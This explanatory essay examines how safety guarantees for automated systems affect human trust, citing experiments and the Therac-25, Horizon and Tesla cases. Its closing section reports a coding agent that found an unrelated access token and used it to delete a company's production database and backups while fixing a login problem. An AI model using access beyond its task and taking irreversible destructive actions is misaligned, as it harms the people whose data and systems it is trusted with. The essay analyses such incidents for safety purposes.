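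Published percentages are hard to interpret without their denominators. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports 23.9% for trusting wrong outputs (49 cases) and 4.6% for distrusting right ones (5 cases), which implies totals of about 205 and 109. A reader still has to find out whether the 205 were all the wrong outputs or all the trusted ones, because 23.9% is the rate at which doctors accept errors only if they were all the wrong outputs.

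All of these measures assume a verdict that is clearly right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output is often partly right, and that its influence can build up over a long conversation. In these cases, they suggest recording how much of the output survives in the final version and whether the user opened the sources. A lawyer who keeps 95% of a draft and opens none of its citations has relied heavily on the tool, even if the draft turns out to be correct.

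## Preparing for the first failure

Some failures will eventually get past even careful checks of a system's output. Surprise can then delay detection, lead people to the wrong diagnosis, or change their trust more than the failure justifies. NASA slides on why people cope badly with automation failures distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to understand it. Preparation that helps with one may not help with the other.

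### Drivers who saw the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers on a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself, with a person in the back seat simulating the automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it.

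These drivers had accurate information about the car's limits. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60 of them had classroom training and 16 had written instructions, which explained that they would have to intervene for hazards such as objects in the lane. Even so, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

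Drivers who had to keep their hands on the steering wheel crashed about as often as those who did not (9 of 30, compared with 12 of 46). Drivers who reported high trust in the car showed surprise about as early as those who reported low trust, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the high-trust drivers steered only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked.

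Many of these drivers realized too late that the car was not going to respond. Someone who expects a safeguard to act will give it time to do so, and may have little time left to react if it doesn't.

All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, but they rated their trust after the crash, which may have influenced their answers. No group received an exaggerated description of the car, so the experiment cannot show whether the accurate instructions prevented any crashes. In related tests, nobody crashed when the car alerted the driver to take over before the same event. That remedy requires a system that can detect its own limits, and a weapons scanner that misses a knife gives no alert.

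Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied what they told 96 drivers about a car's ability to handle curves. They told some that the car would handle most curves and might need help "in rare circumstances", and the rest that it might have difficulty with curves. For some drivers in each group, the description did not match the car's real ability. Drivers with high expectations had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before a staged emergency on a test track. The interval for that ratio runs from about 1 to 9.

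In the emergency, the car either drifted out of its lane or approached a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. The description made no significant difference to how long the emergency lasted. This suggests that inflated expectations don't always slow people down, although neither description promised that the car would never fail. The measure was also imprecise, because the car's cruise control could end one of the two emergencies without the driver. Some drivers waited to "see what the car would do". Waiting was harmless there, but it led to a collision in the experiment by Victor and colleagues.

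### The first wrong answer from a reliable aid

Operators may find an automated aid hardest to doubt the first time it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid suggested a diagnosis, and engineering students could check it against the system's readings. On average, the students opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to check the diagnosis.

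When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students using it followed the advice. Of the 18 who did so, seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed but missed that the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it did not. A record that a lawyer opened every cited source therefore does not prove that the lawyer took in what the sources said.

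In a second experiment, with 88 students, the aid correctly diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults in a row before the critical error. Some students had seen it make a mistake at the start. Errors affected trust and checking more than correct advice did. In earlier experiments with a similar task, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Both findings support showing operators a failure before they start work.

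It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Sanchez observed in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that research on reliability had focused on how often automation makes errors and almost completely ignored when they occur. An employer should not assume that one early drill will protect people a year later.

### Pilots and automation surprises

Pilots who notice that something is wrong may still not know why. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes events in which an aircraft's automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How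 did I get into this mode?"

An automation surprise can begin well before anyone notices. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system changes mode based on its own logic and sensor readings. The crew is now wrong about what the aircraft will do next, but nothing looks wrong until the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Crews have usually discovered the mistake from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, sometimes with too little time left to recover.

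Woods and Sarter found the risk of surprise greatest when three conditions occur together: the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A coding agent working unattended can meet all three. If its classifier allows a command that deletes customer records, the screen looks the same as after a harmless command. An engineer who believes the classifier "blocks dangerous commands" may blame a faulty query or a colleague, and leave the agent running while they investigate.

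A more accurate claim would help with the gap in understanding but would not improve the feedback or make the agent wait for instructions. Woods and Sarter mainly blame design and training, not exaggerated promises. They give no rate for these breakdowns but report that most had no serious consequences, because pilots' expertise usually made up for the system's defects.

### How far trust should fall

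A failure is evidence about a system, so it may justify some loss of trust. Suppose an engineer knows that a classifier missed 11 of 100 dangerous commands in a test, and then sees it miss the next dangerous command in use. If the cases are comparable, the estimated miss rate rises only from 11% to 11.9% (12 of 101), so the engineer's trust should hardly change. An engineer who thought the miss rate was zero now knows that figure is wrong but has no other estimate to replace it.

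People often react to a system's mistakes more strongly than the evidence warrants. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people chose whether to stake a reward on forecasts by an algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Someone who abandons a useful system also misses the later successes that might have restored their trust.

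Trust does not always fall after a failure, but behaviour can still change. In the study by Russell and colleagues, drivers' trust ratings rose over the session and did not drop significantly after the emergency. However, the odds that they kept their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half, and when they had a video to watch, the share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by 8 percentage points.

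How operators should adjust also depends on the kind of error. They should check what the system did not flag more closely after a miss, and what it did flag more closely after a false alarm. Mayer, Fisk and colleagues (2006), in *Don't Let Me Down*, gave people high, low or neutral expectations of a collision avoidance system that produced either false alarms or misses. People with high expectations relied on it more at first and too much overall. Only those with neutral expectations began to adjust to the kind of error it made.

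This result counts against both exaggerating a system's reliability and understating it to keep people alert. The effect may be temporary, since in a warehouse experiment that Mayer and colleagues reported in 2009, expectations stopped influencing use once people had gained experience.

Operators cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which errors to expect. The mine-detection aid in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* had two settings, and half of the trials at each setting contained a mine.

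| Setting | Mines missed | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 11 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 83 of 100 |
| More false alarms | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 83 of 100 |

An operator who knows only that the aid is 83% accurate cannot tell whether one setting will miss more than twice as many mines as the other.

### Whether a warning softens the loss

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues tested the effect of explaining an automated aid's errors to students who used it to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted. A vendor could therefore use a plausible explanation to keep people relying on a poor system.

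Two driving simulator experiments in Germany tested the effect of giving drivers explanations in advance. In the first, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive for some of the 31 participants, signalled the problem and stopped safely at the roadside. These drivers' average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then recovered to 5.74 after further driving without errors.

In the second experiment, 23 people experienced the malfunction. Eleven had learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. The other 12 had learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and had practised a malfunction. Average trust fell by 0.47 points in the less informed group and 0.08 in the better informed group. Only the larger fall was statistically significant. The explanation had not significantly reduced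 trust before the drive, which should reassure vendors who fear that admitting limits will deter users.

The explanation may have mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, but without learning its cause, and their trust still fell briefly, by 0.63 points, when the car malfunctioned later. However, this comparison is across two experiments with small groups. One fall was statistically significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two falls differed.

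These experiments support telling people in advance why errors may happen, but neither tested a stated miss rate. The closest evidence for a fuller safety claim is the cruise control study by Beggiato and Krems, in which trust fell among drivers whose description had left out the real problems. But low expectations did not help people adjust to errors in the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, and more than a quarter of the drivers on the test track crashed despite accurate instructions. An accurate claim may protect trust without helping people respond faster.

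None of these experiments used a language model. Glare on a sensor is an easy cause to understand, but a vendor often cannot say why a language model made a particular mistake. The vendor could still tell operators which kinds of task produce the most errors, and an experiment could test whether that works as well as telling them the cause.

### Rehearsing the response

A team preparing for its first failure should start with the failures that testers have already found, and choose those that would do the most damage. For the coding agent whose classifier missed 20% of dangerous scripts, a plan might look like this:

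| Likely failure | Sign outside the classifier | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier passes a script that deletes production data | The number of records drops suddenly | Revoke the agent's database access |
| The classifier blocks a correct repair during an outage | The outage continues after the session ends | Ask a second engineer to read the command and run it by hand |
| An update switches the classifier off | A project that normally has several blocked commands a day has none | Stop the agent until the classifier blocks a harmless test command |

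A classifier gives no warning when it misses something, so the signs of a miss come from outside it. A school should therefore treat a tip-off about a knife as a possible scanner failure, even if the scanner has raised no alarms all morning.

The first action should not depend on knowing the cause. The drivers who hit the obstacle would have avoided it if they had steered before wondering about the car. One comment Woods and Sarter heard from airline training managers was that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". An unnecessary stop can also do harm, so the team should agree in advance which signs justify one. Revoking database access for ten minutes does little harm on most days but may do more during an outage.

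The fallback also has to be simple. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle" in which people have to handle more information as the trouble gets more serious, so a clumsy system demands the most attention when they have the least to spare. During a failure, a one-line command that cuts off the agent is more useful than a 20-page recovery manual, although operators will need the manual later.

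Earlier training can show engineers that the classifier misses scripts. A drill should have them recover from a miss, on a copy of the database and without knowing the day in advance. The team can record how long the engineers take to notice the loss, cut off the agent, identify the cause and restore the data. If they notice the loss within two minutes but take 40 to suspect the classifier, a better idea of how it fails, or a log of every script it has passed, will help them more than a louder alarm.

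Drills take time from other work, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that they already had less training time than new systems required. A team that has time for only one drill should rehearse cutting off the agent and restoring the data, because those steps would also help after a failure that nobody predicted. Rehearsing them can limit the damage from a fundamental surprise while people work out what they had misunderstood, though it cannot prevent the surprise.

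### Correcting the claim

Before launch, the company should name the person who will correct the safety claim after a failure, and give that person authority to do so without approval from the sales department. The correction should reach operators through the same channels as the original claim, so if the company promised protection in a training video, it should correct the claim in a training video and not only in a website footnote.

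If a company claims that its classifier catches every dangerous command, it has to correct the claim after a single miss. If it claims a bounded miss rate instead, it has to decide whether the miss is consistent with that rate. At a true miss rate of 11%, one miss in ten dangerous commands is unremarkable, but four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The company could agree in advance to withdraw the figure if the classifier misses four or more of ten newly planted dangerous commands. Misses found in ordinary use can't be used for this calculation, because nobody knows how many dangerous commands the classifier processed.

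A single miss can still expose a missing condition. If the agent deletes data through a route that the test never covered, the company should add that exclusion at once, even if the stated rate remains accurate for everything else. A first notice to engineers might read:

> Yesterday the classifier passed a script that deleted 4,000 customer records. We have restored them. Our published miss rate for scripts is 20%, so we expect misses like this, but this script used a method we had not tested. Until we have tested that method, the agent should not run scripts on production data. We do not yet know why the classifier missed the script. Priya Shah will send an update by noon on Friday.

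The notice lists the cause as unknown. An early guess at the cause could restore trust before anyone has fixed the problem. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, explanations for an aid's errors restored trust in it even when that trust was unwarranted.

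## Reviewing an incident for the part a guarantee played

The notice to the engineers doesn't identify the cause of the deletion, so reviewers still have to find it. If the company had also promised that its classifier "prevents" such deletions, reviewers need to determine whether that promise contributed to the harm. They may blame the promise for an accident that would have happened anyway, because a broken promise looks damning after damage has occurred. They may also overlook it, because system logs record commands but not what people believed.

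### Five questions

A reviewer can separate the promise from the other causes by asking:

1. What did the maker claim, and to whom?
2. What evidence did the maker have at the time?
3. Who relied on the claim, and what did they do or leave undone?
4. What would those people have done if they had heard a bounded claim instead?
5. Which other causes would have been enough to produce the harm?

A safety guarantee includes anything operators heard about the product's safety in training or by phone, and anything the product's name implies, so reading the advertisements is not enough. The best evidence of reliance dates from before the incident, such as an email cancelling a check because the vendor had ruled out the fault. Later recollections are weaker because operators and vendors can each gain by blaming the other.

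To judge the other causes, the reviewer imagines the same events without the claim. If the harm still happens, the claim was not necessary for it. The claim may still have delayed the diagnosis or let the failure happen again, so the reviewer should consider the first failure, the delay and any repeats separately.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In a further experiment, students could not set aside the outcome even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had never heard it.

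Hindsight bias also affects judgements of blame. In an experiment published by Kamin and Rachlinski in 1995, some people decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Others were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

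The hardest of the five questions is what people would have done under a bounded claim, because it concerns something that never happened, while the others are at least partly about events that leave letters, test reports and logs. A reviewer also knows which check would have revealed the fault, and can easily assume that a better-informed operator would have chosen it over dozens of others. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle despite having accurate instructions, so a reviewer cannot assume that accurate information would have been enough.

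Reviewers can get better evidence by giving the case file, cut off just before the incident, to engineers who do not know what happened. Half of them read the original claim, half read a bounded one, and all say what they would do next. Suppose 20% of the first group would read the script before running it, compared with 60% of the second. The engineer in the real incident did not read it, so they resemble the 80% of the first group who would not. If a bounded claim never makes anyone check less, it would have led 40 of every 80 such engineers, or half, to read the script. If engineers who read a script notice the danger half the time, a bounded claim would have prevented about one in four incidents of this kind.

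Engineers in such an exercise may be more careful than they are on a busy day. A reviewer can avoid that problem with a real-life comparison, if they can find a site where people were told something different or see what the same people did once they stopped believing the claim. The history of a radiotherapy machine includes such a comparison.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the Canadian state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics installed one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical treatment delivered about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but most of the victims probably received more than 8,000. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters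 and government records.

AECL repeatedly told hospitals that such overdoses could not happen. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. In February 1986 the company told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that a patient's injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", and gave two pages of technical reasons. An engineer repeated the assurance in Tyler, Texas, the following month. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

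AECL had poor evidence for its safety claims. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained from the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either number. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then conceded that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no overdose occurred in those hours, the rule of three would support only the claim that the overdose rate was below about one in 900 hours.

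After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch in the mechanism that positions the equipment in the beam. It redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But the company had never reproduced the fault, and it told regulators that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely. If so, improving the switch would have done almost nothing to reduce the hazard.

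In December 1985, three months after the modification, staff at the Yakima hospital saw a striped burn on a patient's hip. The hospital's physicist wrote a year later that, given the claimed improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". By then the hospital had its own failure to explain, but what the staff did at the time supports his account. They ruled out chemotherapy and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did suspect the machine enough to write to AECL in January. After the company denied any possibility of an overdose and said there had apparently been no similar injuries, they recorded the cause as unknown.

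The same staff in Tyler investigated two overdoses three weeks apart, and by the second they had stopped believing AECL's assurance. On 21 March 1986, the first patient felt something like an electric shock during treatment. The hospital took the machine out of service the next day, and two AECL engineers tested it without finding a fault. They told the hospital that an overdose was impossible, that they knew of no others, and that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical problem. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the machine burned a second patient in the face. He died within three weeks, and the first patient died five months after his accident.

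After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately stopped using the machine and worked with the operator to recreate what she had typed. The fault occurred when an operator chose X-rays by mistake, changed the entry to electrons and finished editing within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the software had missed it while setting the magnets, so part of the machine was set for electrons and part for X-rays. AECL's engineers had not typed fast enough to trigger the fault, but within two days of the accident they had measured a dose of 25,000 rads under the same conditions.

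Hager had advantages the second time that had nothing to do with the assurance. He had two injuries with the same error message instead of one, and the operator remembered exactly what she had done. But an answer in March that stated its limits would have given him much of that information earlier. AECL could truthfully have said that it had failed to reproduce the fault, that Hamilton had reported a radiation injury and Yakima suspected one, and that its safety analysis had left out programming errors. The hospital very probably would not have resumed treatment after that answer, although it might have if patients had nowhere else to go.

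Causes other than the safety guarantee were enough to produce the Therac-25 overdoses. AECL had replaced hardware protections used on earlier machines with software. The older Therac-20 had the same data-editing bug, but its separate protective circuits stopped the beam, so the bug blew fuses and injured nobody. The Therac-25's error messages were also cryptic. One clinic reported 40 minor dose faults on some days, so operators got used to pressing a key and carrying on. During the first Tyler accident, the machine displayed an underdose, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

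The first patient would probably have suffered the same injury even if AECL had promised nothing. The assurances mattered more for the later accidents. AECL sent its denial to Yakima 25 days before the first Tyler accident, and an investigation then might have spared both men in Texas. It might also have missed the fault that injured them, since nobody in Yakima had seen the editing fault and that hospital's second accident, in January 1987, had a different software cause.

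AECL kept making such claims. In September 1986 it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its planned corrections would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose does not refute this claim, because the machine there did not yet have the corrections, and an AECL manager said they would have prevented the overdose. The FDA was more careful when it finished its own review. FDA official Edward Miller wrote that the agency could not say with absolute certainty that all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic consequences. Decades later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson found many engineers still so confident in software that they let it replace or control hardware backups.

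### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Therac-25's operators believed the assurances of its manufacturer, AECL. Many users of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, said repeatedly that it was wrong, but investigators, prosecutors and courts relied on the assurances they were given about it.

Fujitsu built Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of these branches, were liable for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often demanded that they repay it or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000, some of them brought by other authorities.

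For years the Post Office defended its Horizon accounting system as "robust". The word specifies no error rate or conditions, and could describe a system that is never wrong or one that usually recovers from its errors. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, examined the technical evidence in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters and found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

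The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, went further, concluding in the first volume of its final report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that bugs had created false gains and losses in branch accounts. The report's *Introduction* applies the same finding to Horizon Online, the system's second version. Williams left the detailed evidence for a later volume because this one dealt with the victims' suffering and compensation. He had begun the inquiry assuming that the version in use since 2017 was "far more robust" than its predecessors, but now warns that this assumption may no longer be justified.

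The law gave the Post Office's assurance extra weight. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who used computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. The presumption avoids much pointless argument about ordinary machines, but a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge it needed error logs and engineers' reports, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

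Even a reliable system would not have justified the presumption in these cases. Suppose 11,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year and Horizon gets 99.99% of them right. The other 0.01% is about 13 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 20, about 40% of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. A court needs to know how often a shortfall like this one turns out to be an error, and it cannot learn that from Horizon's overall accuracy alone or from a claim that the system is "robust".

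A bounded statement to a jury might have read: "Horizon has shown false shortfalls in the past. We have not checked whether it did so in this branch." Later events suggest that this would have mattered. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal, which had far more information about the bugs than the trial courts, quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate or disclose problems with the system. The appeal judges already knew of the scandal, so their decision is an imperfect guide to what a jury would have done in 2006. Some defendants had also pleaded guilty to avoid prison, so they would have needed the information before trial.

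The claim was one of several causes here too. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many cases itself, although it stood to recover the money, and its contracts put the burden of unexplained losses on subpostmasters. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that the scandal "is not one event" and that many people had made harmful choices over two decades. He is right, and an organisation that knew about the bugs and stayed silent could have secured convictions without calling the system "robust". The assurance and the silence reinforced each other, because an accused subpostmaster who heard that the system was sound, and heard nothing about the others who had complained, had little reason to look for a fault in it.

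### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's case is harder to judge because the company published both bold claims and explicit warnings. Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. According to a court order published by FindLaw, chief executive Elon Musk said in October 2016 that every new Tesla had the hardware for "full self-driving". Meanwhile, each time drivers switched on the steering function, the car displayed an instruction to keep their hands on the wheel.

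#### Two federal investigations

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds and that the driver neither braked nor steered. The car's emergency braking did not respond, but no manufacturer NHTSA surveyed had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA closed the investigation without finding a defect.

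NHTSA's investigation did consider misuse. Tesla's engineers had anticipated that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA judged that the company's countermeasures had dealt with any unreasonable risk. The agency noted that Tesla's description of the system's limits was perhaps not as specific as it could be. It placed the name "Autopilot", which had worried other regulators, outside the scope of the investigation, so it closed the case without making a finding about what Tesla's marketing led people to believe.

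NHTSA also reported that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed the steering function. This is weak evidence against treating Autopilot as simply a hazard. The rates included miles driven with Autopilot off, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation, so the comparison was partly between different cars.

Seven years later the agency reached a different conclusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 in which Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault, there was too little information, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

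| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| Total | 467 |

NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and acknowledged in its recall report that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

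NHTSA attributed drivers' expectations to Autopilot's design rather than to Tesla's advertising. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, while its checks on the driver's attention were weak. Drivers could have formed the same expectations from using the same system under the name "Lane Assist". The agency did not compare drivers who had seen different claims, and its figure of 467 crashes is a count rather than a rate, so the report does not establish how much the name or the advertising contributed. The survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety makes some effect plausible, since "Autopilot" led more people than other names did to think hands-off driving was safe.

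#### The names in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 16 December 2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that when the advertisements appeared or at the time of the ruling.

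Tesla replied that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem. That is a fair point about reliance, but the department only had to show that the advertising was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department instead gave the company 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Nobody has yet published a comparison of how California's drivers behaved before and after these changes, which would be better evidence of the names' effect than the ruling is.

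#### A driver who trusted Autopilot

A trial in Miami produced some direct evidence of reliance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

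McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* adds that McGee had already settled with the victims' side, so he had less to gain from blaming Tesla than a defendant would.

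In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla was to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict. One of its objections was that the jury had heard Musk's public statements about Autopilot, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The judge refused in February 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

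The 33% covers Tesla's entire share of the fault, including the design of the car, so it doesn't estimate how much the company's claims contributed. Jurors had no way to measure the effect of Musk's statements separately. McGee's testimony suggests that he expected protection he did not have. If he had read a bounded claim, such as a statement that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle at the end of a road, he might have left the phone on the floor. But drivers who know their cars have no such protection also reach for their phones, so he might have done the same.

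Other crashes blamed on Autopilot may have little to do with it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A reviewer who started from the feature's name instead of the vehicle's data could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

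#### Which buyers saw the claim

A separate group of California owners says Tesla misled them into paying extra for self-driving software that does not work. A judge allowed them to sue together because thousands of buyers had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website that its cars had the hardware needed for self-driving. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the owners could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

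The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and Tesla denies the owners' allegations. The plaintiffs have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Like an incident reviewer asking who relied on a claim, they have difficulty proving that a statement reached a particular person, even though it can have reached most buyers. A company's record of what each operator read and signed in training would make this much easier to prove, although it could also be used against the company.

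#### Advertising to older drivers

The five questions are also useful before an incident. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old woman, travelling to see her family in a car with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla has also told older people that the software "can give you back your freedom", and Musk has said it "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Yet Tesla states on its support pages that none of its features replaces an attentive driver. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes the dispute that followed in November.

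Brian White, a lawyer who represents crash victims, argued that the people who would benefit most are often least able to supervise the car. His reasoning holds up, though personal injury lawyers have an interest in making this argument. Supervising a car requires quick reactions and good eyesight, which tend to decline with age. A University of Iowa study found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than middle-aged drivers to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's software behaves at red lights after reports of six crashes.

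None of this shows that the advertisements have caused a crash, or that these drivers would be safer without the software. Some would stay at home without it, but others would keep driving, and for them the software should be compared with how well they drive unaided. A more accurate claim would not solve the problem by itself, because Tesla has already stated the main limitation in the product's name and on its website, and a driver with failing eyesight can believe that warning and still miss a red light.

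### PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X. The facts support a narrower conclusion than the one many people drew from it, that AI companies' safety promises are worthless.

The agent was running in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was working on a test version of the product when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume turned out to hold the live data. Railway kept the backups with the volume, so they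 were deleted too.

Crane pointed to Cursor's descriptions of guardrails against destructive actions and to its advice that a person should approve risky operations. Those descriptions could well lead a customer to expect an agent to stop before deleting a live database. But they are not a promise that it always will, and they cannot protect data from a token that another company's service accepts without further checks.

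The most damaging belief was Crane's assumption that the token could only manage web addresses. He had created it for that purpose, but it could delete anything in the account. He said that PocketOS would never have stored it where the agent could find it if they had known. This is the clearest statement in the four cases of what someone would have done with better information, though he made it after losing the data. He had inferred the limit from the token's purpose. Nobody had told him the token was limited, and Railway had not corrected him on the screen where he created it.

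The word "backup" may also have misled PocketOS, since most people take it to mean a copy that survives the loss of the original. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS had a separate copy, but it was three months old. A more recent copy with another company would have limited the deletion to a brief interruption, regardless of what Cursor or Railway had promised.

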